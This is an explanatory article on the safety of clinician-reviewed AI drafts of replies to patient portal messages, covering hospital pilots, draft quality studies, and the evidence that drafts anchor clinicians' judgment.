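# Safety risks and clinician anchoring in AI-drafted replies to patient messages

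## How AI drafts of patient messages are made and reviewed

AI-drafted replies are answers to patients' messages that a large language model, software trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, writes for a clinician to check. The patient writes through a patient portal, a secure website or app connected to the hospital's patient record software, the electronic health record (EHR). The draft appears in the clinician's inbox with the patient's message, and the clinician can edit or discard it. Nothing goes to the patient until a clinician has read and approved it, a rule known as clinician review or "human in the loop". The dispute over the practice is about whether a busy clinician who starts from an AI draft will notice when it is wrong or leaves out something the patient needed to hear.

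### Portal messaging and its growth

Patients use portals to ask about symptoms, test results, refills and appointments. The broadest count of these messages comes from a June 2026 study in JAMA, led by researchers at NYU Langone Health, a hospital system in New York. They used records from 2,067 hospitals and 47,100 clinics that run software from Epic, the largest EHR vendor in the United States. Messages written by patients rose 153% between 2020 and 2025, from 0.99 to 2.50 per patient a year (Olsen, 2026, *Patient messages to providers have skyrocketed, study finds*). The number of patients with an active Epic record also grew, from 94 million to 140 million, so the total volume rose faster than the rate per patient.

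The messages added to clinicians' existing work. Over the same years, phone calls fell by only 6% and office visits rose 17%, according to AJMC (2026), a managed-care news outlet, which describes the messages as a largely uncompensated layer of care. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) note in *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* that the US agency that runs Medicare does have billing codes for portal messages, but only for those that involve medical decision-making and take more than five minutes of a clinician's time within seven days.

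Clinicians do much of this work outside office hours. The AMA's *Phone calls stable, but patient portal messages keep piling up* reports on records from more than 280,700 outpatient physicians. Among the primary care physicians in that group, off-hours time in the EHR rose from 10.6 to 11.3 hours a week between June 2019 and March 2022, though messages account for only part of that time. Clinicians in the studies that Guo and colleagues reviewed also complained of constant shifts of attention and a heavier mental workload. Clinicians review drafts under these conditions, often between visits or at home in the evening.

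### One message through the Stanford system of 2023

In 2023, Epic and Microsoft announced that they would put generative AI into the electronic health record. One of the first two uses would be drafting replies in In Basket, Epic's inbox for clinicians. Stanford Health Care, an academic medical center in California, ran one of the earliest pilots from July 10 to August 13 that year. Physicians, nurses, pharmacists and other clinicians in primary care and in gastroenterology and hepatology took part.

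Before generating drafts, Stanford excluded messages that were not in English, had an attachment, or came from a proxy, such as a parent. If a patient attached a photo of a rash, the model received neither the photo nor the accompanying text.

Qualifying messages went to Epic, where OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo sorted each one into one of four categories: general, results, medications or paperwork. Epic had picked this smaller model to save money and computing power. The categories described the subject of a message but not how urgently the patient's condition needed attention. Each category had its own prompt, to which the software added the patient's message, selected fields from the record (name, age, department, allergies and some others) and the last clinic note. A larger OpenAI model, GPT-4, then wrote the draft.

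The clinician who opened the message also saw the draft, and could click "start with draft" or "start blank reply". The first option loaded the draft as editable text, producing an assisted reply, and the second opened an empty box. A clinician who chose the empty box might already have read the draft, so a blank start at Stanford is an imperfect stand-in for a manual reply, which is written without any draft.

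Clinicians replied to 12,844 messages during the pilot, and 9,621 of them (75%) had a draft available. Most of the others had no draft because of Stanford's exclusion rules. The remaining 627 had none because of technical limits, in some cases because the material was too long for the model. Draft utilization averaged 20% across clinicians. This is the share of a clinician's replies that started from the draft when one was available.

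GPT-4 drafted each reply using only its training and the prompt. Information in an older note, a letter from another hospital or a call a nurse had taken that morning could not affect the draft unless it also appeared in the selected fields or the last clinic note, which might have been months old. GPT-4 also could not ask the patient questions before writing, as a nurse on the phone would. It wrote the draft before a clinician had decided whether to renew the prescription, change the dose or see the patient that day, so it had to guess that decision or leave it out.

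*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) includes an example of how a finished reply can differ from its draft. The study looked at a very similar Epic set-up at a Dutch academic hospital in 2024. One patient there had recently had norovirus and needed to send in a stool sample. The draft explained that the virus can stay in the stool for up to three weeks after the symptoms and advised sending the sample after that. The draft was fluent and relevant, but the physician's reply advised waiting four weeks instead, named the test the sample was for (calprotectin, a marker of gut inflammation), and explained what might follow if the value came back high.

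The Dutch software required clinicians to open each draft for review before sending it, but this cannot guarantee that they read it closely. The clinicians also had no access to the prompts, so they could not check which instructions had produced a given draft.

### Epic's tool in 2026

Many hospitals know Epic's reply-drafting tool as Augmented Response Technology (ART). Epic (2025) listed reply drafting as live in April of that year and planned to add a function in the last quarter that gathers medications, results and other details relevant to a patient's message. Epic's public page *Artificial Intelligence* identifies the models only as "models, like GPT-4".

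*Less Typing and Forwarding, More Caring* (Snider, 2026) describes the tool at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, which moved from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 in August 2025 and to GPT-5.1 in April 2026. Other hospitals may run other versions. Emory's system now uses 16 message categories in place of Stanford's four, and a message can belong to several. Each category adds its own "snippets" to the prompt. Some are short instructions, and others pull data from the patient's record. For instance, a question about changing a medication because of a test result counts as both "medication" and "results", so both sets of snippets are added. Emory's prompts also include instructions to use the patient's allergies and appointments, and to leave a row of asterisks where the clinician has to add something.

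Hospitals also shape the drafts, and one of Emory's changes matters for safety. After the move to GPT-5.1, drafts tended to include advice on what to do if the patient's symptoms got worse. Emory added an instruction to leave out precautionary advice about urgent or emergency care unless the prompt explicitly asks for it. Such advice is unnecessary in a reply to a refill request, but when a patient reports a new symptom, the instruction makes it more likely that the clinician will have to add the urgent advice without help from the draft.

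Emory has a separate rule for messages that mention symptoms needing further investigation. Staff are to open a telephone triage record and try to call the patient. If they can't get through, they send a brief reply asking the patient to call back or take emergency action. Snider also warns staff that they don't have to use a draft just because one exists. The triage rule is sensible, but it works only if the person reading the message recognizes that the symptom needs a call.

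Some of the limits of 2023 no longer apply everywhere. *Not ‘built in a vacuum’*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that Mount Sinai Medical Center in Miami uses a Spanish-language version of ART. Drafting has also spread beyond replies. Clinicians at Memorial Hermann (2026), a health system in Houston, use Epic's assistant to draft notes that explain test results to patients. Clinicians still review the drafts. At BJC HealthCare and WashU, which share an Epic system in St. Louis, a director summed up the policy as "There is no automation without clinician approval."

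The quality of the drafts is harder to assess because it depends on the model, the prompt and the record data together. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses Generated by Epic*, Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026) asked six clinicians to rate replies to 51 cancer patients' messages without knowing which system had written them. Epic's drafts averaged 2.95 out of 5. Drafts from two systems the institution managed itself, built on GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 4.27 and 4.39. The sample was small and selected, and the ratings do not establish that any drafts were safe, but they suggest that Epic's drafts leave clinicians with more to fix than necessary.

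### Anchoring and automation bias

Two ideas from psychology explain how a draft might change the judgment of the person reviewing it.

Anchoring means that a judgment stays close to the first answer a person sees, even when that answer is poor. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, a 1974 article in *Science*. In one experiment, they spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants and then asked what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. The number had nothing to do with the question, but people started from it and adjusted too little.

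Unlike the random number from a wheel of fortune in the classic anchoring experiment, a draft usually contains relevant information, so staying close to a good one is reasonable and saves effort. The concern is that a clinician may notice a problem in a poor draft, make a correction, and stop editing too soon.

The term "automation bias" comes from research on aircraft cockpits. In the 1990s, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka used it for the habit of relying on a machine's output instead of looking for and checking information oneself. This research separates two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on a machine's wrong advice without checking it against other available information, or even when that information contradicts it. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no prompt, as when a pilot misses a fault that the instruments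 show but the warning system did not flag.

A colleague's rough draft could anchor a clinician just as an AI draft can. Anchoring can also happen without trust in the draft. A clinician can dislike a draft, rewrite half of it and still end up with a reply closer to it than if they had started from scratch. Automation bias, by contrast, is a failure to check the tool's output, and it tends to grow with confidence in the tool.

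The order in which a clinician reads the patient's message and the AI draft probably matters. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, contrasts two patterns of use. In one, the clinician forms a view before consulting the system and treats the output as one piece of evidence. In the other, the output anchors the clinician's judgment, and the clinician settles disagreements by deferring to the system. Sánchez presents these as ends of a scale and does not claim to have observed two types of clinician. When an inbox displays the message and the draft together, it is up to the clinician to form a view before reading the draft.

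### An invented example: fever during chemotherapy

The following message and drafts are invented. A woman who had chemotherapy nine days ago writes through the portal in the evening: "Is my infusion on Thursday still on? I've been a bit shivery and had a temperature of 38.4 °C (101 °F) this afternoon. Can I take something for it?"

Chemotherapy can leave a patient with too few white blood cells to fight an infection, which can become life-threatening within hours. Fever may be the only early sign. A safe reply tells her to get emergency care now, though phoning her would be better. The message would have qualified for an AI draft under Stanford's 2023 rules because she wrote it herself, in English and without an attachment.

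Suppose the draft tells the patient that a mild fever is common after chemotherapy, that she can take acetaminophen and rest, and that the team will see her on Thursday. The clinician, who has already handled forty messages that evening, shortens a sentence, adds a friendly closing and sends it. This is an error of commission because the clinician sent advice that the patient's own message showed to be wrong.

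Now suppose instead that the draft confirms the Thursday appointment, says the team is sorry she feels unwell and gives the clinic's phone number. The clinician checks each statement, finds that all of them are correct and approves the reply. This is an error of omission, because the draft left out something a safe reply needed. Proofreading the draft will not reveal the gap, so the clinician has to reread the patient's message and work out what the reply should address.

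With either draft, anchoring could produce a third outcome, in which the clinician notices the fever and adds a line asking the patient to call in the morning if it has not gone down. The edit shows some thought and makes the reply safer than the draft. But without a draft, the same clinician might have told her to go to the emergency department that night.

### The two positions

Supporters of AI drafting argue that the drafts are safe enough for hospitals to use to reduce inbox work. They see each draft as only a starting point, and expect clinicians, who must read and approve every reply, to correct or discard the poor ones.

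Critics respond that some drafts are dangerous as written, and that clinicians can easily approve a fluent reply that omits urgent advice. They also argue that a draft changes the reviewing clinician's judgment, which weakens the check that supporters rely on.

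## The case for clinician-reviewed drafts

The hospitals that first tried AI drafts are among their main defenders. *AI assists clinicians in responding to patient messages at Stanford Medicine* (Armitage, 2024) presents the drafts as a way to cut clinicians' inbox workload and relieve burnout. Devin Mann, an informatics director at NYU Langone, predicted that AI messages would soon match human ones in quality and usability "with this physician approval in place".

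On this view, a bad draft matters little, because the clinician writes what they would have written anyway. A good draft saves them the effort of writing another polite, complete answer. The model can therefore be wrong fairly often without harming anyone, provided that clinicians spot the bad drafts. Researchers have mostly measured how often clinicians use the drafts and how they feel about them, and have done much less to study whether clinicians spot the bad ones.

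### The Stanford results

The results of the Stanford pilot appeared in JAMA Network Open in 2024. The researchers enrolled 197 clinicians and analyzed 162, leaving out early testers, people who were away and those without a regular clinic. The pilot had no control group. The researchers compared the five weeks when everyone had the drafts with an earlier five-week period, from May 29 to July 2. They took reading and writing times from the EHR's activity log. They surveyed the clinicians before and after, and 73 of the 162 completed both surveys.

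| Measure (lower is better) | Before | With drafts | Statistically significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, before starting a reply | 113.0 seconds | 118.3 seconds | No |
| Writing the reply | 146.7 seconds | 149.5 seconds | No |
| Reading and writing together | 259.7 seconds | 267.9 seconds | No |
| Task load, a survey score for mental effort (0 to 100) | 61.3 | 47.3 | Yes |
| Work exhaustion, a survey score for burnout (0 to 4) | 1.95 | 1.62 | Yes |

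The drafts saved no measurable time, yet clinicians reported less effort and exhaustion. The researchers suggest that editing may tire people less than writing, even when it takes as long. One respondent said the drafts helped with "translation", putting medical understanding into language for patients, a task this person had never noticed doing before.

That explanation is plausible, but the improvement looks too large for how little the drafts were used. The average clinician started from a draft 8.6 times in five weeks, or less than twice a week. Such rare use seems unlikely to have cut mental workload by almost a quarter, although the survey respondents may have used drafts more than other clinicians did. The researchers warn that the scores may look better because the tool was new and because people tend to respond well to being studied. More than half of the clinicians did not complete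 both surveys, and without a control group nobody can tell how much the scores would have changed without the drafts.

### Two ways to count draft utilization

Stanford's headline draft utilization rate of 20% is an average of individual clinicians' rates, so clinicians who sent few replies count as much as those who sent many. On average, each clinician had a draft available for 59.4 replies and used 8.6 of them, for a lower pooled rate of about 14%. Clinicians used drafts for roughly 1,400 replies in the whole pilot.

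The 20% and 14% figures differ because people with few messages tended to have higher rates. If one clinician uses 5 of 10 drafts and another uses 10 of 100, their individual rates average 30%, but together they used 15 of 110 drafts, or 14%. Similarly, individual rates among Stanford's gastroenterology physicians and advanced practice providers (such as nurse practitioners) averaged 24%, but as a group they used only about 9% of the drafts available to them. The 20% is the better guide to how readily clinicians took up the tool, and the 14% to how many replies began as AI text.

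Supporters can take either number as reassuring. Clinicians passed over about six drafts in seven, so they were plainly not approving whatever appeared on the screen. But starting from a blank reply does not show that the clinician found a medical fault in the draft. Tone was the most common subject in the survey comments, and 14 of the 26 comments about it were negative, as were 8 of the 11 about length. One person complained that typing a reply from scratch was faster. A clinician who discards a draft because it is wordy may never have judged its advice, and the discarded drafts are not evidence about the 1,400 that clinicians kept.

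### "No adverse safety signals"

The Stanford paper's conclusion reports "no adverse safety signals", but this does not establish that the replies were safe. The study's listed outcomes were draft use, time in the inbox and survey answers, and did not include the accuracy of the replies patients received or what happened to those patients afterwards. The researchers would have learned of a harmful reply only if someone had noticed it and mentioned it.

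Five of the clinicians' nine comments on accuracy were negative, as were four of their five on completeness. One respondent described drafts that were "not completely accurate" but easy to correct, which is how supporters expect review to work. But that respondent was describing errors they had caught, and survey respondents cannot report errors they missed.

The pilot was also too small to rule out rare harm. Even if someone had checked all 1,400 assisted replies and found none dangerous, the true rate of dangerous replies could have been as high as about 2 in 1,000, by the usual statistical rule of thumb. That rate would matter in a hospital system that sends hundreds of thousands of replies a year. A fair reading of the sentence is that no one reported any problems during a short trial that was not designed to find them.

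### A randomized test in San Diego

UC San Diego Health ran a study with a stronger design the same summer. Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, randomly assigned 52 volunteer primary care physicians to get the drafts immediately or three weeks later. They also followed 70 colleagues who did not take part. Across 10,679 replies, access to drafts increased reading time by an estimated 21.8% and the length of replies by 17.9%. Writing time fell by 5.9%, which could be due to chance. The team had planned the study to detect a 20% saving, and the 95% confidence interval for writing time (16.6% less to 6.2% more) excludes a saving that large.

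Tai-Seale and colleagues suggest that physicians may have spent longer reading because they were checking the drafts for hallucinations (fluent but false statements), though they also note that there was more text to read. In the group that got drafts first, the median reading time rose only from 26 to 31 seconds. One draft printed in the paper is 103 words long, which takes most adults about 25 seconds to read. Physicians who chose "start with draft" could keep reading while they edited, so the log does not prove that they skimmed, but a five-second increase is weak evidence that they reviewed the drafts carefully.

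The paper's examples make a better case for review. One patient wanted to switch to a larger dose of a medication because the pharmacy had it in stock. The draft offered to write the prescription and recommended an appointment to discuss the change. The physician kept the friendly opening but removed the offer, told the patient that the dose was fairly high and asked what they thought about the risk of side effects. Supporters of review have this kind of edit in mind, made by someone who knew what the patient was taking and thought about it. The researchers chose three examples to illustrate their numbers, so the examples cannot show how often physicians made such corrections.

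Christopher Longhurst, the study's senior author, said in a statement from UC San Diego that longer replies suggest higher quality and that the drafts lowered physicians' cognitive burden. Length is a weak measure of quality because a reply that starts from a long draft tends to be long even if the clinician adds nothing useful. One physician who strongly recommended the tool also worried about "inaccuracies that I may miss due to busy workload".

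### Draft quality and use in New York

Supporters also argue that the drafts are about as good as what clinicians write unaided. In *Large Language Model–Based Responses to Patients’ In-Basket Messages* (2024), Small, Wiesenfeld and colleagues at NYU Langone asked 16 primary care physicians to rate replies without knowing whether GPT-4 or staff had written them. On a five-point scale, the AI drafts scored 3.53 for information content and the human replies 3.41, a difference that could easily be chance. The AI drafts scored higher on communication style, 3.70 to 3.38. Physicians would rather have started from the text than from a blank page for 69% of the AI drafts and 65% of the human replies.

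The comparison shows that manual replies have faults too. Among replies rated poorly for content, physicians called 62% of the human ones incomplete, compared with 33% of the AI drafts. But the raters hardly agreed with one another. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.11 for information content and close to zero for usability. The researchers had also removed messages that a rater could not judge without outside information such as lab values, which left out some of the cases where a draft is most likely to go wrong. In several comments on the weaker drafts, raters criticized them for missing the urgency of the patient's problem. The ratings describe unedited AI drafts that no patient received, so they do not test clinician review.

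*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), a later study led by Soumik Mandal and Oded Nov, analyzed the records of 75 health professionals using the tool at a large New York health system from October 2023 to August 2024. The professionals used 19.4% of the drafts they were shown, and changes to the prompts raised the rate from 12% to 20% during the study. The median response took 331 seconds with a draft and 355 without, a reduction of about 7%.

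But the software wrote a draft for every message, including the 80% that got no reply. If the 19.4% is a share of replies, as at Stanford, about 20 of every 100 messages got an answer, and about four of those answers began as drafts. At 24 seconds each, those four drafts would save 96 seconds, which a one-second glance at each of the other 96 drafts would cancel out. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* reports that reviewing, editing or ignoring drafts often offset the time saved. The researchers still think the tool could make communication more efficient if it wrote drafts only when they were likely to help.

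### The wider evidence

Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025) reviewed 23 studies in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* and concluded that AI could write empathetic replies comparable in quality to those of experts. They also found inconsistent performance, risks to patient safety and limited use in practice. In one live deployment, clinicians used 12% of drafts. In another, they used 17.5% at first and 35.8% in a follow-up that added nurses. Use was much higher at the Dutch hospital described earlier, where physicians started from the draft in 58% of replies.

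In the reviewed deployment where use began at 17.5% of drafts, clinicians used only 2.6% with few or no edits, which supports the claim that they rarely send AI text as it stands. If the 2.6% is a share of all drafts, though, it could amount to about one in seven of the drafts they used, which is less reassuring. In their more recent count of 35 studies, Guo and colleagues again found low adoption and a near-universal need for edits in live pilots. Most of the 35 studies used simulated or de-identified messages, so they offer little evidence about how clinicians handle drafts during a working day.

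### Time and workload in 2026

The largest test of the time-saving claim comes from Columbia University Irving Medical Center in New York, which introduced Epic's drafts across the organization in December 2024. The study, published in JAMA Network Open and summarized in *AI Portal Replies Do Not Always Save Time* (Yesil, 2026), covered 983,154 first replies by 1,542 clinicians between March 2023 and May 2025. After the rollout, turnaround time rose by 8.6% overall but was 29.5% lower when clinicians used a draft.

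Both results can be true. Clinicians probably choose drafts for simpler questions, which they would have answered sooner anyway, so the 29.5% may overstate the time a draft saves. The 8.6% is also uncertain, because other changes at the hospital after December 2024 could have slowed replies. The share of replies that clinicians sent after hours did not change significantly overall. It fell by 3.67 percentage points when drafts helped with daytime questions about test results, and rose by 4.52 points when patients wrote outside office hours. Yesil attributes the rise to ready-made drafts making it easier to answer from home, which helps the waiting patient but does little to relieve the clinician.

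*Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients* (Xi, 2026) describes work by Poursoltan and colleagues, who found that messages involving clinical interpretation took the most time each, while edits about scheduling took the most time in total. Better access to appointment data might remove much of the scheduling work. Time spent on clinical interpretation is harder to count as waste, because the case for review depends on the judgment clinicians apply there.

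*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026), a Dartmouth study, compared AI drafts with clinicians' responses to estimate how much editing the drafts would need. The researchers concluded that editing a draft may take longer than writing a reply, according to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026). Timothy Burdick, a physician on the team, told Today's Hospitalist that shorter drafts would be easier to fix, and that physician oversight will always be necessary however good the models get. The team's doubts weaken the claim that drafts save time more than the claim that review makes them safe.

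### A California law that relies on review

California has written the supporters' assumption into law. AB 3030, in force since January 2025, applies to health facilities, clinics and physicians' offices that use generative AI to write to patients about clinical matters. Each message must include a notice that AI generated it and instructions for reaching a human. The law exempts messages that a licensed or certified health care provider, such as a physician or nurse, has read and reviewed, but not those read only by other staff.

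In UC San Diego's 2023 pilot, the software added a line by default telling patients that part of the message "was generated automatically" and that the named doctor had reviewed and edited it. In a survey that Hu and colleagues describe, 1,455 members of a patient advisory committee preferred lightly edited AI replies to physicians' own, but were slightly less satisfied when told that AI had been involved.

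The exemption makes sense if review turns a draft into the clinician's own message. But the law sets no standard for how carefully the clinician must read the draft, and patients who aren't told that AI drafted a reply have less reason to question it when it seems to miss the point.

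## The case that drafts endanger patients and steer clinicians

The critics' main evidence comes from a simulation at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. In *The effect of using a large language model to respond to patient messages*, Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024) asked oncologists how much harm GPT-4's drafts could do if nobody edited them. They also compared replies the same oncologists wrote with and without drafts, to see whether drafts changed the advice patients would get.

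### One hundred simulated messages

The study used fictional cancer patients. Danielle Bitterman, an oncologist and the study's senior author, wrote example cases with the portal messages these patients might send. GPT-4 produced 100 more in the same style, and Bitterman edited them for realism. Each case gave the patient's age, diagnosis, treatments and medications, and a summary of the last visit. GPT-4 separately drafted a reply to each message.

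In a study in 2023, six radiation oncologists first wrote replies themselves, as they would in their own clinics, then edited GPT-4's drafts until they were fit to send. The researchers did not tell them who had written the drafts, and the oncologists guessed a human 31% of the time.

Each of the six oncologists handled 26 messages with a draft and 26 without. Two oncologists rated each of 56 drafts and one rated each of the other 44, for a total of 156 ratings of 100 drafts. The overlap let the researchers check whether two doctors would give the same patient the same advice.

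In 11 of the 156 ratings (7.1%), the oncologist judged that the unedited draft could cause severe harm, and in one (0.6%), death. The oncologists also called the draft acceptable without changes in 58% of ratings and said it made them more efficient in 77%.

The harm figures are opinions about drafts that no patient received. Two ratings can concern the same draft, so the 12 most serious ratings came from between 6 and 12 of the 100 drafts. The survey's wording is printed in the 2023 preprint by Chen, Guevara and colleagues, *The impact of responding to patient messages with large language model assistance*. One question asked how likely the draft was to cause harm, and another asked how bad the harm would be if it did occur. An oncologist could therefore answer "severe" about a draft that seemed unlikely to hurt anyone. The oncologists rated the likelihood of harm as low 82% of the time,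 and they may have done so when giving some of the 12 most serious ratings.

The preprint's abstract gives a different count for severe harm and death together, "11/156 (7.7%)". Eleven ratings would be 7.1%. The preprint's results list 11 ratings of severe harm and one of death, which is 12 ratings, or 7.7%, so the 11 in the abstract is almost certainly a slip for 12.

Multiplying the 7% by the number of messages a hospital receives would be misleading. The oncologists thought the patient was having a severe medical event in roughly a fifth to a third of cases, which is probably a higher share than in an ordinary inbox, where many messages are about refills and appointments.

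### Misjudged acuity

Most of the harmful drafts misjudged or failed to convey how urgent the patient's condition was, and so recommended the wrong action. Mass General Brigham, the health system that runs the hospital, said in its announcement that these drafts usually failed to tell the patient to seek immediate care. Wrong medical facts were a much smaller part of the problem.

A milder sample case in the preprint's supplement illustrates the difference. A 55-year-old man, two weeks into chemotherapy and radiation for lung cancer, writes that he has been unusually tired for a week and has trouble completing his daily tasks. He asks whether he should be concerned. The draft gives standard advice. It explains that fatigue is common with his treatment, lists five ways to manage it and tells him to talk to his oncologist if it "worsens or becomes unmanageable", which leaves him to judge how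 urgent the problem is. The manual reply in the same supplement starts by asking what other symptoms he has and which tasks he is struggling with. Anemia or an infection can also cause fatigue during chemotherapy, and a doctor can't judge the urgency without asking.

Chen and colleagues conclude that medical board exam scores are a poor guide to whether a model can draft replies to patient messages. An exam question normally contains the facts needed to answer it, but a patient may not know which facts to mention.

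### The evidence for anchoring

The oncologists' manual replies averaged 34 words. When they started from AI drafts, which averaged 169 words, their replies averaged 160, nearly five times as long as the manual ones.

To compare the advice, Bitterman and a second physician recorded which of ten kinds of content each reply contained, such as an instruction to come in urgently or a plan for what to do if symptoms got worse. The overall mix of content in the assisted replies was not detectably different from that in the drafts (p = 0.81), but it differed clearly from that in the manual replies (p < 0.0001). The drafts contained more education and self-care advice than the manual replies and were less likely to include an instruction to come in or a statement of what the doctor would do.

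Drafts also made the doctors' replies more alike. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance level and 1 is full agreement, rose from an average of 0.10 for manual replies to 0.52 for assisted ones.

Chen and colleagues suspect that the oncologists were adopting GPT-4's assessments rather than just using it to phrase their own. They name anchoring and automation bias as likely causes and ask to what extent such a tool makes a doctor's decision rather than supporting it.

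The evidence is weakest on urgent care, which matters most for safety. Because 56 messages had two assisted and two manual replies, the researchers ran the comparison twice, once with each set. Assisted replies recommended urgent care less often than manual ones, but the difference was statistically significant in only one comparison (p = 0.018 and p = 0.18). The evidence is firmer for other actions, as oncologists who started from a draft were less likely in both comparisons to say they would order a test or prescribe something.

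### Other explanations for the same results

The oncologists had been told to edit the draft and could not start from a blank reply, the option Stanford's clinicians usually chose. Some of the similarity in length and content therefore comes from the task itself. Live use provides a partial check, because clinicians at the Dutch hospital that Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues studied could ignore the draft. Those who used more than a tenth of it kept about 86% of its words, but they may have picked the drafts that needed little work.

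The p value of 0.81 means that no difference was detected between drafts and assisted replies, but it doesn't show that they match. The comparison also used totals, so if an oncologist added urgent advice to one reply and deleted it from another, the totals would stay the same even though both patients got advice that differed from the drafts.

The oncologists always wrote their manual replies first, so practice or fatigue could have affected the assisted ones. According to the preprint's abstract, they edited drafts for "26 new scenarios", which would mean that each doctor's manual and assisted replies were to different patients. In their systematic review, Hu and colleagues marked the study down on two of five quality criteria, representative participants and confounding.

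The rise in kappa looks different when broken down by type of content. The preprint's supplement gives these values:

| Content of the reply | Agreement, manual replies | Agreement, assisted replies |
|---|---|---|
| Extensive education | −0.02 | 0.90 |
| Clarifying questions | 0.03 | 0.78 |
| What to do if symptoms get worse | −0.08 | 0.70 |
| Self-care at home | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| Urgent visit | 0.41 | 0.24 |
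| Action by the doctor, such as a test | −0.12 | −0.02 |

Agreement between doctors rose most on explanations and other material that GPT-4 had drafted for both and that both could leave in. This could be an improvement, since a busy oncologist may never find time to write a good explanation. Agreement on urgent visits fell. It should have risen if both doctors had adopted GPT-4's assessment of urgency wholesale, so the fall is evidence against that. The fall may also be noise, because kappa is unstable when few replies contain the item. Neither reading offers patients much reassurance, because whether they were told to come in that day still depended heavily on which doctor opened the message.

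The preprint also gives conflicting figures for a direct test of whether drafts changed how sick a patient seemed. According to the text, the share of ratings describing a severe medical event rose from 22% without drafts to 34% with them, but the supplementary table shows it falling from 33% to 22%. The table's figures would fit the critics' fear that a calm draft makes a patient seem less ill, while the text's would count against it.

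The oncologists noticed some of the problems. They made larger edits to the drafts they considered more harmful, and they often added phrases such as "to come in". But nobody rated the edited replies for safety, so the study doesn't show how many of the dangerous drafts would still have been dangerous after editing.

A better test would randomly give doctors either a draft or a blank reply box for each message, and let them discard the draft. To isolate anchoring, researchers could give some doctors a draft with urgent advice and others a draft without it for the same message, and check whether the replies follow the drafts. Outside clinicians could rate the final replies for safety without knowing how the doctors had produced them. Trials with planted errors, covered in the next section, do part of this.

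### Bitterman's position

In Mass General Brigham's announcement, Bitterman said the technology could reduce clinicians' burden and educate patients better, and called human review "an essential safety step" but not "a single solution". Bitterman worries that clinicians will miss more errors as they come to rely on the tool. Bitterman therefore wants hospitals to monitor the quality of the models and train clinicians to supervise them, but does not call for abandoning drafts. The paper goes further and argues for evaluating these models as rigorously as any other software that counts as a medical device. Mass General Brigham was piloting AI drafts when the study came out.

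### A comparison with eye doctors

A later study, *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), avoided several of the Boston study's problems. Nine eye doctors in India answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery. For each question, one doctor wrote an answer from scratch, another edited a GPT-4o draft directly, and a third told the software what to change. The researchers varied the order of the methods, and other doctors rated the answers without knowing which method produced each one.

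The assisted answers scored better on accuracy, completeness and safety. Answers written from scratch received 14 harmful ratings, compared with 7 for directly edited drafts and 5 for drafts edited by instruction. These results support the view that closer agreement can come with better replies.

The doctors nonetheless described something very like anchoring. When they could edit the text directly, they changed only 34 of 144 drafts. One doctor would have told patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair, but left in the draft's advice of one week because the draft was "not completely wrong". Another said the AI answers "can manipulate our thinking".

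Drafts can therefore change a doctor's advice and still improve the average answer. But the questions in this study were routine and the drafts were mostly right, so it offers little evidence about emergencies that the draft missed, where anchoring would do the most damage.

### How good the drafts are now

The researchers generated the Boston drafts with a 2023 model and their own prompt, so the drafts' error rate does not apply to current tools. Newer studies still find that drafts more often miss what the patient needed than state something false.

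In *Use of a Medical Communication Framework to Assess the Quality*, Lee, Richards and colleagues (2025) examined 201 drafts from Epic's tool at Ohio State University. Two physicians compared each draft with accepted standards for talking to patients. They found only strengths in 26.4% of the drafts, only limitations in 27.4%, and both in 46.3%. The drafts did well at sounding respectful and badly at giving information. Among the drafts replying to general messages, 56 had problems with information. Of these, 34 did not address what the patient wanted to know, and 11 were wrong. When one patient asked about donating a kidney, the draft gave information about donating blood.

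The two physicians would still have used at least part of more than half of the drafts for general messages. That may be sensible, since a polite opening can be worth keeping, but it confirms that how often clinicians use drafts is a poor measure of draft quality. The study's percentages are also dated, because the drafts came from GPT-3.5 in 2023 and 2024. The model had little access to patients' records, and the team chose the messages for variety.

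The Dartmouth study, *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, used newer models and measured the gap between a draft and the reply a clinician wrote independently. A language model that the researchers had trained for the purpose compared the two texts sentence by sentence. It counted the material they shared, the material the clinician would have to delete and the material the clinician would have to add. The researchers then calculated two shares:

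- precision = shared ÷ (shared + deleted), the part of the draft worth keeping
- recall = shared ÷ (shared + added), the part of the clinician's reply already in the draft

The best commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with a prompt listing eight themes of a good reply, reached a precision of 0.20 and a recall of 0.43. Clinicians would have deleted about 80% of its text and added more than half of what they wanted to say. The harmonic mean of precision and recall, which estimates how much editing the draft saves and stays low if either is low, was 0.26.

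When the researchers used another clinician's reply as the draft, the score was 0.24. Clinicians' replies differ so much that a low score does not make a draft bad. The same result also strengthens the case for anchoring. If even a good draft shares only about a quarter of its content with what a clinician would have written, a clinician who keeps 86% of a draft is probably sending a different reply than they would have written alone. This is suggestive at best, because the two figures come from different hospitals and measure different things.

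The Dartmouth team also found that models often gave a medical assessment without asking about symptoms, which is a likely reason why drafts misjudge acuity. Three small models without special prompting asked about symptoms in 2% of replies and offered an assessment in 89%, compared with 36% and 34% for clinicians. In an example from Dartmouth's news office, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux complained of constant nausea. The AI draft suggested that the medication might require some changes to her diet, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant. A prompt that listed the eight themes raised the small models' rate of symptom questions to 26%, so hospitals may be able to fix much of this. The researchers generated all the drafts offline, and no clinician edited them in a live inbox.

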